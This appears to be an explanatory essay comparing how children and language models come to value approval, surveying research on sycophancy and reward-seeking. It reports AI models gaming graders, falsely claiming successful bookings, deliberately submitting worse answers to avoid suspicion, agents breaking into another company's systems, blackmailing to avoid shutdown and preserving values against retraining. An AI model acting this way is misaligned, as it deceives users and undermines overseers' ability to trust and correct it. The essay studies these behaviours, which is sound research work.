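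Engineers could stop adjusting an AI's desires but let it go on learning about the world. Its final desires would then depend partly on which ones it happened to acquire first, but Byrnes is more worried about how it would apply them to new situations. Suppose an AI that wants to be helpful meets an unhappy religious fundamentalist and has to decide whether talking him out of his faith would be helpful. A person who wasn't sure could consider the case from several angles and see how she felt about it, which Byrnes thinks means consulting her inborn social instincts. The AI would have only its concept of helpfulness to consult, and that concept would shift as the AI learned more.

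Some readers of Byrnes's essay thought he was underestimating current language models, which they said already judge unfamiliar moral cases quite well. Byrnes doubts that these cases are new to the models, since the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it.

Stopping training at the peak of Gao and colleagues' curve would require the gold score to locate the peak, and nobody has that score outside an experiment. Byrnes also doubts that desires start out good and then go bad. He thinks an AI would learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because people get annoyed when they catch it. Stopping early would then preserve the wrong desire. He regards the penalty used in RLHF as a mostly separate matter, since it limits changes in behaviour and not in desires.

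He is more interested in stopping only certain updates, and he thinks human compassion works this way. Part of the brain learns to recognise other people, but only while faces, voices or touch show that someone is there. When nobody is there, it still responds to the thought of someone but stops learning, so we don't learn to stop caring about our friends while they are away. This is very similar to switch P on the grid.

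Byrnes illustrates the result with a button that would vaporise a planet of happy aliens and get his spouse a small bubble tea. He wouldn't press it even if nobody would ever know, because the thought of the aliens suffering is unpleasant in itself. One reader thought at least a few per cent of people would keep pressing, and that fear of getting caught does more than compassion to keep people decent. Another pointed out that for most of history people were untroubled by slaves suffering in front of them. Byrnes replied to the first reader that he uses compassion only to show that such a motive is possible, not that it is common.

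This selective stopping keeps a standard from fading, but it also preserves the standard's mistakes. If the mere thought of a spider can set off real fear, as Byrnes proposes, a fear of harmless garden spiders may survive thousands of encounters. The learner going round in loops on the grid has the same problem, because its internal reward has lasted but rewards the wrong thing.

### A standard that corrects itself

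To escape the dilemma, a learner would have to find and repair the faults in its standard after its caregiver has gone. It can't invent information about what the caregiver wanted, but it may have evidence it hasn't yet used. For example, the girl who stopped pulling the cat's tail might have started avoiding the cat altogether. Years after her father's death, she might remember that he used to let the cat sleep on his lap, and realise she had misread his frown.

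Researchers could look for this on the grid. They would train the internal reward on a twelfth of the data, so that it was sure to have faults, and store more episodes with the caregiver in the learner's memory. After she left, half the learners could use these memories to revise their internal reward and half couldn't. The researchers would keep a hidden record of the feedback the caregiver would have given.

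Suppose the learners with usable memories started going in loops, then revised their internal reward and returned to the green square. They would have corrected their standard if the revised reward also predicted the hidden record better than the old one had. Otherwise, they might have returned for some other reason.

The experiment would also need learners whose caregiver really had wanted them to go round in loops. If these learners gave up the loops too, they would have a built-in dislike of loops, which happened to be useful when the caregiver had not wanted loops.

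A learner that can revise its standard can also make it easier to satisfy. The researchers should therefore add something like Metoyer's button, an action that sets the internal reward to 0.4 whatever the learner does, and leave it out of training. A learner that aimed only for internal reward would use the button as soon as it understood the effect, whereas one that aimed for what its caregiver had wanted would not, because it could predict that using the button would make it stop going to the green square.

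## What language models trained on approval have learned to value

When users would rather hear something pleasant than something true, they give language models a milder version of such a button. Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them, is a common worry about models trained on approval.

Suppose a model gave honest answers throughout training and its raters liked them. It may have learned the raters' standard and now value honesty. It may instead value approval, and be honest because it expects people to like honesty. Or it may have only picked up phrases and habits that earned high ratings. If it then finds out that its raters now prefer flattery, it should switch to flattery before any new training only if it values approval. Researchers can distinguish the other two possibilities by testing the model in an unfamiliar situation,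 where a standard still applies but a habit may not.

### An update that flattered people

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Three days later, OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

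A small change in how the reward signals are weighted can have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives 0.8 to a frank answer and 0.6 to a flattering one, while users give them 0.4 and 1. If user ratings make up 20% of the reward, the frank answer scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72 and the flattering one scores 0.68. At 30%, the frank answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training now favours flattery.

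The GPT‑4o update did well in OpenAI's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and released the update. Its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but that evidently wasn't enough to outweigh a reward that favoured it. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

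Flattering habits are enough to explain what happened, and neither account shows that the model cared about ratings. In a sense it had learned its raters' standard quite well, because people liked these answers when they read them. But a person rating a single reply right after reading it may use a different standard from the one she would use a month later, after seeing the results of the advice.

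### Pleasing people who are easily pleased

OpenAI changed several things at once, so its case doesn't isolate the effect of user ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already studied that effect with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its makers had trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the cycle repeated with the updated model.

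In one of four settings, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate it badly when it mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the other three settings, it learned to agree with extreme political opinions, to play down the risks of harmful choices, and to encourage people who wanted to take drugs or steal. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

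Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give them harmful encouragement but still gave everyone else sensible advice. The researchers report that this happened even when the users weren't described as gullible, so long as something in the conversation set them apart.

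A small incentive was enough to teach the model to manipulate people. Suppose the 2% of users who are susceptible like only harmful advice, and the rest like only good advice. A model that always gives good advice pleases 98% of users. A model that tells the two groups apart and gives each the advice it likes pleases everyone, a gain of two percentage points.

Filtering the training conversations helped in some settings. When a second model removed conversations it classified as harmful, the booking assistant stopped falsely telling users that their bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk them out of their trips instead. Mixing in safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was.

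The model hadn't learned the standard of most of its users, because it abandoned that standard with the others. It may have learned to value approval, or it may have learned two separate habits, one for each kind of user. When Williams and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning, it almost always defended harmful advice as good for the user and rarely gave an openly harmful motive. They call this motivated reasoning, after the human tendency to find arguments for what one already wants to do. This reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. No real people took part in the experiment, though the result requires only that a few real people reward bad advice.

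### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers can test whether a model values approval by changing what it believes will win approval, without rewarding it for anything new. This is like telling the girl who stopped pulling the cat's tail that her father will never frown again, and watching what she does.

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, built a model that passed a version of this test. They taught it 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), one was that reward models score recipes higher for containing chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. Another was that they penalise a particular feature of Kotlin code. The model learned to cater to these preferences, including some that training had never rewarded it for satisfying. The researchers then trained it to hide what it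 was doing and challenged other people to find out.

The model catered to a preference it had never been rewarded for satisfying, which a habit of adding chocolate can't explain. It seems to have combined a general tendency to give responses that reward models score highly with its beliefs about which responses those are. But Marks and colleagues set out to create a model with a hidden objective, so their success shows that training can produce this tendency, but not how often it appears by accident.

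In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for reward-seeking in a model that nobody had trained for this purpose. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, when an automatic grader scored its work and before any safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. In the other's, these preferences are reversed. The documents never showed an AI acting on either preference, so the model couldn't simply imitate that behavior.

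Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a piece of work.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

When the early version believed that the grader rewarded finishing, its odds of breaking a promise roughly doubled, from about 0.32 to 0.67. The late version's odds rose nearly 70-fold, from about 0.10 to 6.7. The late version had already broken promises at about the higher rate before it read any documents, so the documents changed its behaviour mainly when they suggested that honesty would score well.

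The researchers found the same trend in matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Over training, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or OpenAI's leaders. Its choices changed comparatively little when the documents left out the grader and gave the other parties conflicting preferences.

This is the clearest evidence so far that reinforcement learning can give a language model something like a taste for approval. Turner had second thoughts about whether training strengthens a model's interest in reward, but in these versions of o3 it apparently did, at least in coding and similar tasks. However, the approval came from an automatic grader, not people, and the results don't show how the model behaved after safety training.

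The method also does not show why a model follows its grader. The model might treat a high score as good in itself or pursue one to avoid changes to some other goal. Minsky's student raised the same difficulty about Carol and the mud.

### What rewarded cheating teaches

Models can learn different things from the same approval. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Training that rewards open cheating can make a model misbehave in other kinds of situations. Højmark and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has begun to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the job. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) notes that later corrections didn't carry over beyond chat-like settings.

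Engineers can reduce this effect with inoculation prompting, in which they tell the model in a training task's instructions that cheating is acceptable there. The model may write the same code and get the same reward, but the cheating now means something different because the model is following instructions. Similarly, a boy who gets sweets for bluffing at cards learns something different from a boy who gets them for lying to his sister.

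A theory in which reward simply strengthens whatever preceded it is consistent with this, because the instructions are part of the situation s in the learning rule. But it doesn't explain on its own why the instructions change what the model does in other situations. One explanation is Ho and colleagues' view that what a learner takes from praise depends on what it thinks the praise was for.

Højmark and colleagues describe the remedy as partial. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, mention an experiment in which documents presenting such cheating as acceptable failed to prevent wider misbehaviour once a model had learned to cheat. Perhaps a model has to be given permission in the task itself, just as a child who bluffs would need to know that she is playing cards.

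Training a model to cheat also seems to make its behaviour depend more on what it believes about its grader. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's publicly available model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat. Changing what it believed about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

Højmark and colleagues cite related observations from Anthropic's system cards, the reports the company publishes about new models. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their answers to suit. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader it hadn't mentioned. A Claude Mythos model that had gained improper access to the correct answers submitted a deliberately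 worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

A model can be aware of a grader without wanting to please it, just as a student can guess the exam questions and still care about the subject. The card for Claude Fable 5 reports that when researchers pushed the network's activity away from its internal representation of a grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward, so that representation was affecting its behavior.

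The most serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research found when they spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' reasoning. The agents seemed driven mainly by how the test's scorer worked. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, writes in his summary that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. If the score was never going to be used in training, they were working for approval that could bring them nothing, as Wolfe's chimpanzees would have been if they had kept collecting tokens after they could no longer exchange them.

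### Teaching reasons and character

Other experiments have had more success in teaching models a standard. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Anthropic's models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over three such dilemmas.

The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations. This only reduced the rate to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values and reasons, the rate dropped to about 3%.

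In the most efficient training set, users faced the dilemmas and the assistant gave them thoughtful advice, so the assistant itself faced no such temptations. Three million tokens (short pieces of text) of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the examples most like the test. A model that had learned only habits should have gained most from practising nearly the same situation, so this result suggests that the model learned a standard. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader set of tests. The advice had to be good, however. Without the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

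Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the principles and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. Together these cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the improvement from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. This supports Anthropic's claim that explaining the reasons for its constitution makes good values more likely.

Less encouragingly, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers suspect that in those cases it fell back on what it had learned from science fiction about how AIs behave. Its standard seems to have belonged partly to a character it played, whereas a girl called Carol would presumably still be ashamed of the mud if people started calling her Anna.

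What a model reads before it is trained on examples also affects what it learns from them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models different written specifications of their values, then trained both on the same examples, and found that the models could end up with different values. Similarly, two girls might get the same praise for sharing after one grew up on stories about fairness and the other on stories about making friends. They would share equally often at home but might act differently when sharing with someone was fair yet unlikely to win a friend.

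Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, found that behaviour learned from documents about principles can also extend to new cases. Their training included no harmful requests, but it made models better at resisting attempts to trick them into answering such requests.

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to adopt each of 11 characters, including a loving one, a sarcastic one and a saboteur. They described each character in about ten first-person statements. They first trained the model to prefer answers in character to its ordinary ones. The model then wrote 10,000 reflections on itself and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and they trained it on those texts.

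The researchers measured the change without asking the models to describe themselves. They told each model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", and not to say which, and another model judged which it had chosen. The three models' rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving character. When told to stop role-playing, models also kept the trained characters more reliably than characters set up by a prompt.

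This shows that written statements can create a broad and fairly durable set of preferences. But many of the traits concern manner, and a model can be gentle without good judgment. The method also produced models that sabotage, so it teaches a model whatever standard the statements describe.

### How steady the values are

A standard should lead to similar judgments in similar cases. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested this by rewording medical dilemmas in which values such as a patient's wishes and her welfare could conflict. Three leading models changed their decisions less than 9% of the time on average, compared with 3% when given the original wording again. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 much less stable, with inconsistent answers to more than half the questions over five runs. But the task was to choose an emoji for a tweet,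 and many people with firm values would also be inconsistent in that choice.

Models don't always apply the same standard when they write as when they judge. *VALCON* (2026) asked models to write something that expressed a given value, then had them judge the text with no memory of writing it. One Qwen model was right 94% of the time on a separate test of value judgments, but its judgment of its own text matched the value it had meant to express only 71% of the time. Judging well and acting on the judgment are separate skills, so a good score on a test of ethics is weak evidence of what a model will do.

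A harder test is to reward a model for breaking its standard. Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of gpt-oss-120b, on five rules. Two of the rules were to avoid harm and never to cheat on evaluations. Two others were arbitrary preferences, for certain cheeses and for America, which made it easy to check that the training had worked. The researchers then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems.

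After 60 steps of this training, the model with the rules gave harmful answers to 60% of new disguised requests, compared with 82% for an ordinary gpt-oss-20b. After 120 steps, the two were about equally harmful. A model whose rules didn't cover harm resisted the training about as well, so the rule against harm didn't cause the delay. Reminding the trained models of their rules did not make them refuse again.

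The rules did affect the trained models' reasoning, but mainly as something to get around. Before 92% of their harmful answers, their reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for example because an improvised knife was "just a small weapon". The ordinary model's reasoning included such an argument before only 34% of its harmful answers. People also argue their way around rules, which shows that they at least know they need an excuse.

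Some effects of the character training persisted in situations the new rewards didn't cover. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks still cheated about half as often as the ordinary model on short writing tasks. The preference for the cheeses mostly lasted, but the preference for America often faded, even when later training didn't reward the opposite. Explaining the rules made little difference, though the work of Kutasov and colleagues might lead one to expect otherwise. The explanations may have been less persuasive than theirs, since one version justified honesty by its benefits to America. Khursheed and colleagues also tested only one small model, with one round of character training for each set of rules.

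Other studies disagree about how long the effects of such training last. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) reviews cases in which values learned from documents persisted through reinforcement learning and others in which they disappeared. *Alignment midtraining for animals* cites a finding that further training quickly erases what earlier fine-tuning taught, while behaviour learned in pretraining is much harder to erase. Some models have acted to preserve their earlier values under new training.

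### How models differ from children

Byrnes's view of children explains the experiments with new rewards fairly well. He expects a learner to keep adjusting to whatever its reward function currently rewards, and Khursheed and colleagues' models lost their rule against harm within 120 steps. He also predicted that a robot rewarded for visible obedience would care about what its engineer sees, and the late version of o3 cared more about its grader than its makers. Most of what the models retained was unrelated to the new rewards.

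Yudkowsky is also right that a lesson depends on the machinery already inside the learner, but that machinery needn't be inherited. Li and colleagues trained models on the same examples, and the models generalized differently because they had earlier been trained on different texts. This is encouraging for Viteri's view of nurture, but it also means that engineers have to train models on the right texts before approval can have the effect they intend.

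The view that praise is information fits the experiments on inoculation prompting and on giving models reasons. Its weakness is that models, like children, can understand a rule but lack a strong enough motive to obey it, as when a model argues for getting around it.

Minsky's theory is the hardest to apply, because models have no bond with anyone. A child ignores most strangers' opinions of what she should want, but Williams and colleagues' model learned to encourage harmful choices from the approval of one user in fifty, and its training included no check on whether those users deserved to be listened to. By the test that Bowlby cited, the grader comes closest to resembling a parent, because it responds quickly and to every answer. The resemblance is only in how the two respond. Nothing here suggests that a model feels affection for its grader, though a newly hatched goose will follow even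 a cardboard box just because it was there and moving.

Language models also have no body, so they have no hunger or pain that could make them reconsider what their raters taught them, or make approval rewarding by association with relief. Robinson and Berridge's rats, by contrast, wanted salt as soon as they needed it, whatever training had taught them. Once engineers stop training a model, nothing it does brings any reward, and its tastes can't fade through extinction, however rarely anyone satisfies them.

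The last difference is the order of learning. A baby enjoys or fears a face long before she knows the word "honest". A language model is trained on text about honesty, exams and teachers' pets before anyone rates its first answer, so it has already learned that graders exist and can be fooled. Learning this isn't enough to make it a flatterer, since the early version of o3 had also learned about graders but gave them much less attention than the late version. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model act on what it had already learned.
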